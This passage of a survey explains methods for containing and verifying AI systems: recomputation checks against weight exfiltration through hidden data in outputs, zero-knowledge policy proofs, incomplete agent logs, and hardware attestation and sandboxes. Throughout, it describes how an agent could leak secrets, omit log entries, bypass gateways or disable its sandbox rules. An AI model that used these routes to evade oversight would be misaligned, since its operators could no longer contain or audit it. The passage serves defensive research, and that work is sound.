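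They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chat logs. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could send less than 0.5% of the data an unchecked server could, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The paper's graphs use per cent, so the lower figure is probably intended. The rate applies to single tokens, so if errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and more than 99% at the higher one.

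### An illustration of the slowdown

For example, a service might send 100 billion tokens a day from a model with 1 terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits). A token chosen freely from the model's whole vocabulary can carry about 16 bits, and the check reduces this to 0.5% of that amount.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | 16 | 0.08 |
| Bits per day | 1.6 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁹ |
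| Days to send the weights | 5 | 1,000 |

Rinberg and colleagues give a similar example with heavier traffic, in which the time rises from about one day to more than 200.

The 16-bit figure applies only if the attacker can send any token at all, which would produce gibberish. If fluent text could carry only 1 bit per token, the theft would take 80 days without the check. The check would then slow it by a factor of 12.5 rather than 200, but the theft would still take 1,000 days, by which time the stolen model might have lost most of its value.

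The paper proves a tighter limit for the case where the accomplice does not know the seed. With a choice of two tokens at about 2% of positions, little more than 0.02 bits per token can get through, and the theft in the illustration would take almost 4,000 days. But the limit assumes that near-ties occur independently, and an attacker might find prompts that produce more of them.

All of this depends on the weights being large. At 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit secret key could leave in 3,200 tokens, only a few pages of text.

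### Raising the alarm

The check detects hidden data but stops it from leaving only if the operator holds each reply until that reply passes. Holding replies would slow the service. An operator who checks only a sample has to decide how much evidence justifies an investigation, and Rinberg and colleagues leave that question open.

It is difficult to decide when a mismatch should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four open models and found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of honest tokens did not match on recomputation, and that 41% to 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch. When they used the 2025 classification to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, nearly every honest series of 250 replies triggered it.

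The paper's own test accumulates evidence over many replies. A score starts at 1, rises when a reply has mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain, and otherwise stays level or falls. It is calibrated on honest traffic so that an honest server's score is not expected to grow. That score then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, the alarm threshold, however long the monitoring lasts. Adding another 1 in 200 for calibration errors brings the maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, as long as the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same.

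This test caught attackers who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model. Attackers who knew the seed could imitate honest noise more closely, and some of them leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token for all 250 replies without being detected. On the two mixture-of-experts models, the test almost never caught them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks can limit the channel but cannot remove it, so small secrets can still get out.

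A more serious limit for AI agents is that Rinberg and colleagues defend against a corrupted server but exclude the case in which the model itself reveals the secret. Recomputation would therefore let through the example agent's search phrase containing the password, as an inference proof would.

### Recomputation compared with proofs

Recomputation works well against weight theft because the party that wants the check already has the weights. Rechecking one reply in a hundred, with a third of the compute used to generate it, would add about 0.3% to the total compute, while FlashProve takes about 72 times as long as ordinary inference.

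Several methods require less computation than a full proof and still give the checker something to compare. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to the largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer, which rounding disturbs less than small ones. The slightest rounding difference would completely change an ordinary hash, so TOPLOC stores the numbers in a form that allows approximate comparison. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and checking can be up to 100 times faster than the original run. In tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

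*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run. The verifier follows a random path back from the output to the input and checks at each step that the value follows from those before it. Checking isolated random values would work less well, because in the paper's experiments the differences between models appeared mostly in the late layers. The prover needs milliseconds instead of minutes, but the method only reliably detects a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, and it reveals some information about the weights. In a variant with two servers, at least one of which is honest, the client can identify the correct answer in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the model's size.

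These methods are weak for containment because they mainly check the model's internal values. A thief can get past them by running the right model and changing only the choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues object that a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and obtain matching fingerprints. To limit hidden messages, a check must also cover the random choice of each token.

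A cryptographic proof of every token and every random choice would leave no room for hidden data in the text, because exact integer arithmetic allows only one correct token at each position. Sable comes close to this. But the proof is also data that leaves the server. Zero-knowledge proofs contain random numbers that the prover chooses, and at almost 19 MB per request, a FlashProve proof could hide far more data than the reply itself. If the aim is to contain the server, a trusted gateway should check the proof and then discard it.

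*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours cryptographic proofs because anyone can check them and they do not depend on trusted hardware. This advantage matters when the parties have no reason to trust each other, but it matters much less to a company guarding its own server, which has to trust its gateway anyway.

### Verifying a whole data centre

States that agreed to limit AI development would face the same problem on a larger scale. Each would want evidence that the others' data centres were doing only declared work. Here, the party being checked would own the building and every machine in it, and would not want to hand over its model weights or its customers' data.

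*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, trusted by both the data centre's owner and the verifier, that would hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving the data centre. The device would use *network taps*, which copy the traffic on a cable. Under a similar design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the verifier receives only signed hashes, and the owner keeps the data. When the verifier later asks about some of the traffic, the owner has to produce data that match the hashes and show that a declared workload accounts for the data. The owner can't substitute different data at that point, because they wouldn't match the hashes.

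Someone then has to rerun part of the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes doing this in a data centre that all parties trust to keep secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) instead proposes that the owner and the verifier each supply computers they trust and compare the results. Either side could then expose a false result from the other, but the verifier's computers would still have to be prevented from leaking the owner's secrets.

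Taps at the outer boundary would not reveal a secret training run whose results stay in the building, so a verifier needs evidence from inside to detect one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers it more practical to tap the connections between servers, which carry around 100 gigabytes per second, than to tap individual chips, where the rates reach terabytes per second. Another option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which can block large training runs while allowing a finished model to answer requests.

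The verifier could also check that memory holds nothing undeclared, for example by filling it with random data and asking for the contents of randomly chosen locations. Random data cannot be compressed, so an owner who keeps something else in memory has to discard some of the random data. If 5% is missing, the owner has only about a 0.6% chance of answering all 100 out of 100 random questions correctly. This check works only if the machine cannot fetch the missing data from elsewhere, so it also depends on control of the cables.

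Finally, the verifier can add up the computing time to see whether enough is left unchecked for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If checked workloads account for 95% of those hours, 360,000 remain unchecked. That is too few for a run that needs 2 million, but after six months the unchecked hours would add up to 2.16 million. The verifier would then need to check a larger share of the work, or use memory checks that stop a secret run from continuing from one month to the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the argument that too few unchecked hours remain "non-trivial".

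### What exists and what is still a proposal

Rinberg and colleagues have published their code. Their tests used open models and did not simulate an actual theft of weights. They report that Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its systems, a simpler measure that helps even against methods of hiding data that nobody has thought of.

The data-centre systems are mostly designs. The gateway device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is a schematic, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* invites readers to look for flaws in the design before anyone attacks a working system. Some parts have been built or tested. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference, and mentions a working prototype of a bandwidth limiter by the company Amodo. Cankaya's overview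 also links to a first test of memory wiping by Amodo.

Cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to placing taps at a data centre's outer boundary. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that their upfront cost would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, though taps inside it would be harder to introduce. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), it could be possible to verify data centres within a few years, given a serious effort to build the hardware and a mutually verified data centre.

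### Control of the exits

Even a complete set of such devices would cover only the cables they are attached to. The owner might lay another cable, carry out a disk or signal through the building's power consumption, and every recorded hash would still match and every recomputation would succeed. Cankaya's overview therefore adds physical monitoring and isolation from outside networks. The devices would also miss a second, undeclared data centre, a problem that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves to others.

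The claim that nothing else got out therefore depends on controlling the exits. Without that control, even perfect recomputation covers only the traffic that someone chose to record. A verifier could contain a data centre without any recomputation by cutting every connection, which is Lampson's total isolation. Recomputation lets the verifier leave one exit open for useful work while limiting what else can pass through it.

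The exits from the example agent's machine are easier to control than those from a data centre. But the agent may try to bypass its gateway, and software on the same machine can stop it from doing so only if the agent cannot change that software.

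## Zero-knowledge proofs that an agent's actions obeyed a policy

To stop the example agent from putting a password into a search phrase, someone has to check its actions against a rule about what it may do. A compliance proof can show that the actions obeyed the rule without revealing their details.

### From a written rule to a proof

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) is one of the earliest proposals of this kind. Aegis is a security framework for large networks of agents. It gives each agent a digital identity, encrypts and signs the messages between agents, and has an agent prove that an action complies with a policy before taking it.

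In their example, each agent has a clearance from 1 to 4 and each piece of data a classification from 1 to 4. An agent may use data only if its clearance is at least as high as the classification. The rule becomes a proof in four steps:

1. The policy's author writes the rule as a formula: clearance − classification ≥ 0, with both numbers between 1 and 4.
2. A developer turns the formula into an arithmetic circuit. The difference can be at most 3, so two bits are enough, and the circuit can check that clearance − classification = b₀ + 2b₁. Clearance 3 and classification 2 pass with b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 0. Clearance 2 and classification 3 give −1, which fails for the same reason as a log with 21 steps.
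3. The agent fills in the bits and produces a proof. Aegis uses a proof system called Halo2, which needs no *trusted setup*. In systems that do need one, somebody generates secret numbers at the start and has to destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the public numbers and allows the action if the proof is valid.

The limits of 1 and 4 keep the numbers from wrapping around. Without them, an agent with clearance 1 could enter p − 1 as the classification, and the difference would equal 2 modulo p. Adapala and Alugubelly mention such overflows as a way a faulty circuit could grant unintended permissions.

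Their circuit shows how the steps fit together, but it doesn't need zero knowledge. The clearance and the classification are both public, and the only hidden input, the agent's private state, appears in none of the conditions, so the verifier could do the check directly by subtracting 2 from 3.

The evidence that Aegis works is also thin. Adapala and Alugubelly report a median proof time of 2.79 seconds and no successful attack in 20,000 trials, but both results come from a simulation. They drew the proof times from a distribution whose median they had set to about 2.79 seconds, instead of timing real proofs. The simulated attackers never changed their tactics. The formal definition of security counts an attack as successful only if the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads the data without asking the verifier.

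### A document with the wrong label

Suppose a level 4 document is mislabeled as level 2. An agent with clearance 3 can validly prove that 3 − 2 is at least 0, and so read a document above its clearance. With the correct label, the difference would be −1 and the agent could not produce a proof. The cryptography works in both cases, but the circuit receives the document's label and not the document itself, so it cannot detect the wrong label. This is the simplest form of the source-integrity gap.

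The remedy depends on where the wrong number came from. If the agent made it up, the database that holds the document can sign the label, and the verifier can require that signature. If a clerk typed 2 into the database by mistake, the database will sign the wrong label. No proof system can correct that, so somebody has to read the document.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, from August 2026, examines the gap in a working system. A trading agent has prepared an order for a client, and a risk agent must verify that the order is worth no more than $10 million without learning the amount. The trading agent commits to the amount in cents, v, as C = vG + rH, where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and r is a random number that hides v. Such commitments can be added and subtracted, so the risk agent computes 10⁹·G − C, a commitment to 10⁹ − v, without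 knowing v. Here 10⁹ is the $10 million limit in cents.

The trading agent then proves that both v and the difference lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. For an order of $7.35 million, the difference is 265,000,000 cents, which is within the range. For an order of $12.5 million, it is −250,000,000 cents, which wraps round to a number outside the range. The 608-byte proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 milliseconds to check on a single virtual processor.

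These figures make the proof fast enough for almost any agent. But the trading agent could commit to $7.35 million while the order system holds an order for $12.5 million. The paper regards this possible mismatch, rather than proving speed, as the limit on such systems. Its preferred design runs the prover next to the database, so that the agent never handles the amount, and has the database sign the commitment.

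The paper also proposes combining the proof with an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software was loaded on a machine. The attestation contains a hash of the commitment and the request, and the proof depends on a hash of the attestation, so nobody can swap either one for another. So far the system has run only with a mock attestation authority, whose signing key anyone can derive. Even real hardware would certify only which program made the commitment. To guarantee that the program received the true amount, the system would also need an encrypted database connection that the machine's operator could neither read nor alter.

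### What a proof has to be tied to

A proof that a request satisfies a policy is dangerous if an agent can use it to authorize something else. In July 2026, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández proposed that a gateway should demand a proof before each authorization. To prevent misuse, they put six items into the proof's public statement: an identifier of the agent, a hash of the request, a hash of the context, an identifier of the policy version, a *nonce* (a number used only once) and a time. The context covers circumstances that affect the decision, such as whether the agent is working on a test system or a live one. A proof verifies only with the public statement the prover made it for, so changing any item invalidates the proof.

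The table shows what could happen to the example agent's gateway if an item were missing.

| Missing item | Possible misuse of a valid proof |
|---|---|
| Agent | Another agent with fewer permissions copies the proof and presents it as its own. |
| Request | The agent proves that a harmless report is allowed and then sends a different text. |
| Context | The agent obtains a proof on a test system and uses it on the live one. |
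| Policy version | The operator lowers the limit from 40 steps to 20, and the agent presents a proof made under the old limit. |
| Nonce and time | The agent sends the same approved report a thousand times. |

The protection against reusing proofs is only partly cryptographic, because the gateway has to remember which nonces it has accepted. If it lost this list, it would accept old proofs again until they expired. The policy also has to come from someone other than the agent. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, a governance team signs every policy, because a compromised agent could otherwise register a very generous limit and truthfully prove that it had obeyed it.

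A hash of the request is useful only if everyone reads the request the same way. The path `/workspace/../secrets.txt` begins with `/workspace/`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file is outside that folder. A circuit that checks only the start of the path would approve it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández require a standard encoding of each request to avoid ambiguity about what the gateway approved. The operator would also have to resolve such paths before the circuit checks them.

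The prototype implements only part of the design. It ties each proof to an agent and to a hash of the agent's whole plan, but not to the context. The policy is built into the circuit instead of being named in the statement being proved. The circuit has 531 constraints, or arithmetic conditions. Proving takes about 352 milliseconds and checking about 309, both including the time to start the program. The prototype uses Groth16, a proof system that needs a trusted setup, so whoever ran the setup must also be trusted. The security arguments are informal sketches, and no independent expert has audited the circuit.

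Even a complete version would leave a delay between the gateway's check of the context and the tool's action. If the gateway approves a request to read `/workspace/notes.txt`, the agent might replace the file with a link to a password file before the tool opens it. The tool can prevent this by opening the file first and then checking what it has opened, but that protection comes from the tool, not the proof.

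### Which policies fit into a circuit

Circuits handle rules about numbers and lists well. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* names ranges, thresholds, set membership, and combinations of these with "and", "or" and "not". The example agent's whole policy consists of such rules.

A rule such as "no search phrase may reveal confidential information" is much harder. The operator could give the circuit a list of forbidden strings, including the password, but the agent could write the password backwards or describe it. A language model could judge the phrase instead, and the paper mentions a system called NiyamAI that allows a tool call only after receiving a proof that such a judge ran correctly. The proof would show only that the judge approved the phrase. The judge could still be wrong, and an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the judge as well.

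Rules that change often also create extra work. In the prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, each new rule requires compiling a new circuit. They warn that a valid proof can support a wrong decision if the circuit does not express what the organization meant. This is easy to check for a rule like clearance − classification ≥ 0, but checking a circuit against a written policy with hundreds of exceptions would take a lot of work.

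### One receipt for a chain of agents

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, and each agent may produce many proofs. *Recursive proofs* combine them. Checking a proof is a computation, so a prover can run the verifier inside a new proof. If step 2's proof includes a successful check of step 1's proof, and step 3's proof includes a successful check of step 2's proof, then checking only the last proof verifies all three steps and their order.

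Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built a system that runs an agent's program in a zkVM and produces a chain of proofs. These establish that the authorized person started the agent, that its configuration matches a registered one, and that each turn followed correctly from the one before. Proving each turn took 38 to 40 seconds on an Apple M1 computer. Checking took 43 milliseconds after one turn and 93 after three.

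The proof also grew by about 250 kilobytes per turn, from 737 to 1,236. If this continued, 20 turns would need a proof of about 5.5 megabytes and 13 minutes of proving. In principle, recursion can keep the proof size constant, as it does in ZK-DeepSeek.

The language model in this system runs on somebody else's server, so the proof covers the agent's program but not the model. To show that a reply came from that server, Lin and colleagues use *zkTLS*, a proof about the encrypted connection that carried the reply. This narrows the source-integrity gap, but zkTLS needs careful design because both ends of an ordinary encrypted connection hold the same keys. Unless a third party takes part, a dishonest client could invent a reply and encrypt it itself. A genuine reply from the right database may still contain a wrong label.

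*The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, by the company o1Labs, promotes recursive receipts for delegated work. It is a vendor's account of what it is building and gives no measurements. In its main example, an investment fund lets an agent trade under limits agreed with an investor. The investor wants to know that the agent kept to the limits all quarter, but the fund doesn't want to reveal its holdings. A checkpoint compares every action with the policy and issues a proof, and the proofs of all the agents involved fold into one receipt.

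o1Labs is careful to say that the receipt does not prove that the agent followed the policy. It proves that the checkpoint did its job on the actions it received. The company also advises against the technique unless an outsider needs convincing, the data are sensitive and several agents share the work. But it then claims that the verifier learns that "the workflow stayed in bounds", which is true only if no action went around the checkpoint.

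When an agent delegates work, proving that each agent kept to its own policy is not enough. Suppose the example agent, which may not read `/home`, hands work to a helper whose policy allows it. The helper can read that folder and still prove that it kept to its policy. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that each link in the chain must also prove that it passed on no more authority than it had received, but they leave the details to future work. Comparing each helper's scope with the agent's would not enforce limits on totals. If the agent may take 20 steps and gives two helpers 20 steps each, neither helper has a wider scope than the agent, but together they can take 40.

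The reported costs differ widely because the systems prove very different things. The times come from different machines.

| System | What it proves | Proving | Checking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | an access rule | 2.79 s (simulated) | not given | not given |
| Predicate proofs | a hidden amount is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | a committed plan satisfies a policy | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes |
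| Lin and colleagues | one turn of an agent's program | 38–40 s | 43–93 ms | 737–1,236 KB |

For simple rules, then, the agent could produce a proof before every action without a noticeable delay.

### The missing entry

Suppose the example agent reads `/workspace/notes.txt`, searches for a phrase and sends a report. The log has three entries, all permitted. The agent then copies the notes to an outside server over a connection that the logging software doesn't watch. The operator commits to the log and proves that it follows the policy. The proof verifies only because the log omits the fourth action, since the circuit would have rejected a log that included it.

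Operators often protect logs with a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)  
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)  
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If someone keeps a signed copy of h₃, nobody can later delete or change entry 2 without being noticed. But h₃ is the same whether the agent stopped after three actions or took a fourth that nobody wrote down.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this into a general argument. Two histories can leave exactly the same records even though the agent obeyed the policy in one and took an unrecorded forbidden action in the other. Any rule that reads only those records must give both histories the same verdict, so either "obeyed" or "violated" would be wrong for one of them. The only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains, and zero-knowledge proofs computed from the log don't help, because they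 depend only on the entries that exist. Even a complete log of one run could not show that nothing leaked, since a leak depends on how the agent would have behaved with different secrets.

A log can still refute the claim that the agent obeyed, since one entry showing a forbidden action can be enough. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires evidence that nothing is missing, from a record that the agent and its operators do not write. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the company's mail gateway lists four. The gateway's record reveals the omission but doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because people and the agent share the account.

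Experiments show that an agent's log can be false even when its hash chain verifies. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its records as it ran. It left out a reply by the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

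Log entries can also go missing without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of 28 unmodified runs had logs that looked orderly but were incomplete for this or a similar reason.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness and compared the two. In one set of tests, they detected 64 of 66 alterations this way, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, AI models had only the harness's log to read, and one of the better models detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs.

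Other designs expose omissions in different ways. *HANSARD* (2026) has separate witnesses number every event on each channel, so a record that jumps from 2 to 4 is missing an event. An action on a channel without a witness gets no number and leaves no gap. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares a set of files or other objects before and after the run and requires the changes to match the logged changes exactly. This would expose an unlogged deletion but miss the copied notes, because copying a file to an outside server doesn't change the original.

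### Tools that accept only proven actions

Supporters of compliance proofs reasonably reply that proofs can enforce a policy, as well as provide evidence of compliance, if the tools refuse any request without a valid proof. If the server behind `send_report` does this and the gateway records every proof it passes on, the agent cannot send a report that is missing from the log.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* tested this arrangement with a server that accepts trading orders. The server accepted an order within the limit and rejected one with no proof, one with an altered proof, one with a proof made for a different order, and one above the limit. The reply succeeds for that server, but the paper adds that "no proof system constrains an endpoint that remains reachable without one".

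The reply therefore works as a containment argument only if every effect passes through a tool that demands proofs, which is the assumption of effect exclusivity. For the example agent, this asks a lot of the operator:

- **Reports.** Only the reporting service can deliver a report, so it is enough that the service insists on a proof.
- **Searches.** If another company runs the index, it may not support proofs. The operator can give the gateway the only key to the index and have the gateway demand the proof.
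- **Files.** An ordinary operating system opens a file for any program with the right permissions and never asks for a proof. The operator has to remove the agent's direct access and supply files through a separate tool.
- **The network.** Most websites answer requests from anyone. The operator has to block every connection except the one to the gateway.
- **Timing.** A pause between steps is not a request, so no tool can refuse it. The gateway could release requests at fixed intervals, at the price of a slower agent.

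Tools that run code are a particular problem because one valid proof may permit the agent to start a script, which can then perform a thousand actions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) shows that no general procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary tool would ever attempt a forbidden effect. A monitor can still check each effect as the tool attempts it, if the tool runs in a sandbox that sends every attempt to the monitor. A tool that can load code into the operating system's kernel or use the hardware directly bypasses the monitor, and the paper's safety theorem no longer applies.

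The agent must also be unable to interfere with a proven action while it runs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of an agent that deletes or sends messages while a tool is reading the same mailbox. A guarantee about the tool would have to cover those actions too, unless the operator isolates the agent.

Once an operator has arranged all this, it is unclear what the zero-knowledge proof adds. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy and signs a record of the decision, without a zero-knowledge proof. The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds. In a public contest, attackers manipulated the model into misbehaving in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. These results are encouraging evidence for enforcement outside the model, but they are weak evidence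 that it prevents escapes, because a check on tool calls does not cover an agent that finds another way to act.

A zero-knowledge proof is worthwhile if the party checking a request is not allowed to see it, like the risk agent in the trading example, or if outsiders need evidence later. An operator guarding its own agent usually has neither reason when it checks a request. Its gateway can read the whole request and evaluate the policy itself.

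## Proof-of-Guardrail: hardware evidence of which software ran

An operator can check its own agent with an ordinary gateway, but outsiders have only the operator's word that the gateway is running. Attestation gives them some evidence, because a chip signs a statement of which software the machine loaded. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses such statements to show users that a safety check ran before an agent replied. An operator could use the same method to show that an agent was started inside a sandbox.

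### How remote attestation works

The signature must come from hardware that the operator cannot reprogram. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to which program is running. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. Some TEEs hold a single program in an area called an enclave, while others hold a *confidential virtual machine*, which has its own operating system.

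Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check that a particular program is running in a TEE. Jin and colleagues use a version that also covers the program's output:

1. The developer publishes the program. Anyone can compute its expected *measurement*, a hash of the program as the machine should load it.
2. The machine loads the program into the TEE, which computes the actual measurement.
3. The program receives an input x and produces a reply r. It then requests an attestation and supplies a hash of x and r.
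4. The TEE signs a document that contains the measurement and this hash. Certificates link the signing key to a root key that belongs to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, compares the measurement with the published value, and recomputes the hash of x and r.

If the operator raised the example agent's limit from 20 steps to 2,000, the measurement would change completely. The operator could not put the old measurement into the document, because only the TEE can sign it. The verifier can rule out an old document by sending a random number for the TEE to include.

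The TEE does not check where the reply r came from, and signs whatever hash the program supplies. The verifier can therefore trust that the program produced r only if someone reads the published code and confirms that the program submits hashes only of its own replies.

### The design and its tests

A *guardrail* is software that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and blocks those that break a rule. A developer who offers an agent online may falsely claim to use one. Publishing the whole agent would let users check the claim, but the developer may regard the agent's instructions as a trade secret.

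Jin and colleagues put the guardrail into a public wrapper program. The TEE measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent as secret data and passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. The measurement therefore covers the guardrail but not the agent.

Proof-of-Guardrail tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and chats on messaging platforms, running in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. OpenClaw could reach a language model only through a proxy in the enclave, which applied the guardrail and forwarded requests to GPT-5.1. The guardrails included Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

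To simulate cheating, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to expose such changes, so the tests mainly show that the implementation works.

The TEE made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower because of extra encryption and network proxies. In one set of tests, an average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave must keep its whole operating system and the guardrail in memory. Running the server all month would cost about $140 instead of $8, which many businesses could afford.

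GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, so the attestation does not show which model produced a verdict. It shows only that the wrapper sent text to a service and used the verdict it received. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust these services.

The Proof-of-Guardrail demonstration on the messaging platform Telegram also attests only to the reply, not to the user's question. A dishonest developer who relays the messages could get an attested "Yes, that is safe" for a harmless question and present it as the answer to a dangerous one. The full design prevents this by including the question in the hash.

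### What users should not infer

Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". In their tests, Llama Guard recognized only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the other 46% would have got through with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Safe examples made up 41% of those it flagged.

A malicious developer can search for such errors deliberately, because the guardrail is public and the developer can try different wordings on a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with false advice and still presents a valid proof. They recommend that users demand guardrails that the research community has tested and considers good practice. This would make the attack harder, but the developer could still study the guardrail.

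An agent that could run commands in the enclave might also bypass the guardrail by sending its own text straight to the software that requests attestations. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts, which the machine cannot execute. But a prompt can ask the model to run commands, so this helps only if the measured software gives the model no way to run them.

### What an attested sandbox certifies

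An operator could measure a whole sandbox instead of a guardrail. For the example agent, the loaded image would contain an operating system, the restriction to `/workspace`, the 20-step limit, and a network rule allowing connections only to the search index and the reporting service. If the attestation verifies and the hardware works as intended, the user learns that a genuine TEE loaded exactly this image and that software in the TEE submitted a particular message for signing. The table shows which later problems the user could detect from the measurement.

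| Event | Would the measurement reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The operator loads an image that allows all network connections. | Yes |
| The image reads its network rules from a separate file, and the operator edits the file. | Only if an additional measurement covers the file |
| The agent exploits a bug at step 12 and turns off the network rules. | No |
| The company that runs the search index publishes the agent's search phrases. | No |
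| The operator runs a second copy of the agent without a sandbox. | No |

The measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is correct. If the sandbox lets the agent follow links out of `/workspace`, the attestation confirms that this faulty sandbox is running. Publishing the code lets others look for such faults, and a machine-checked proof could rule some of them out. Attestation would then show that the software covered by the proof is the software running on a real machine.

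The measurement also records only what the machine loaded, not later changes. After the agent turns off the network rules at step 12, a new attestation at step 13 can contain the same measurement and a fresh signature. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and attests to the agents, their models and other components. The paper explicitly assumes that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it, and does not try to defend against its later compromise. This is reasonable if the main concern is a dishonest cloud provider, but a containment guarantee has to cover an agent that attacks its own sandbox.

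Attestation may not identify the machine at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine TEE and then divert the client's data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

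### Moving the checks out of the agent's reach

An operator can make a later compromise less dangerous by running the checks on a separate virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has taken complete control of its own virtual machine, including the operating system, and puts the network rules, file rules and credentials in a second virtual machine, the Airlock VM.

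The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. It reaches files and the network through two virtual devices, both served by the Airlock VM. Firmware beneath the two machines lets them share a region of memory but stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, the computer that runs both. Neither the host nor the agent can change this arrangement once it is in force.

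Even if the example agent exploits a bug and disables every restriction inside its own machine, it can open a connection only through the Airlock VM, which still applies the original rules. This design provides a physical basis for much of effect exclusivity, the assumption that every external effect passes through the checked interface.

The agent also receives fake keys, which the Airlock VM replaces with the real ones in approved requests. An agent that finds a key in `/workspace` and an unexpected route to the network would therefore still have no working key to the reporting service. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that this protection fails if the service accidentally repeats the real key in its response.

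The Airlock VM also writes the log, since an agent that controls its own machine could omit entries. It sends the records to an append-only ledger outside the device, and a new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has stored a record of it. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock VM, the earlier records remain, but new records and the network and file rules can no longer be relied on.

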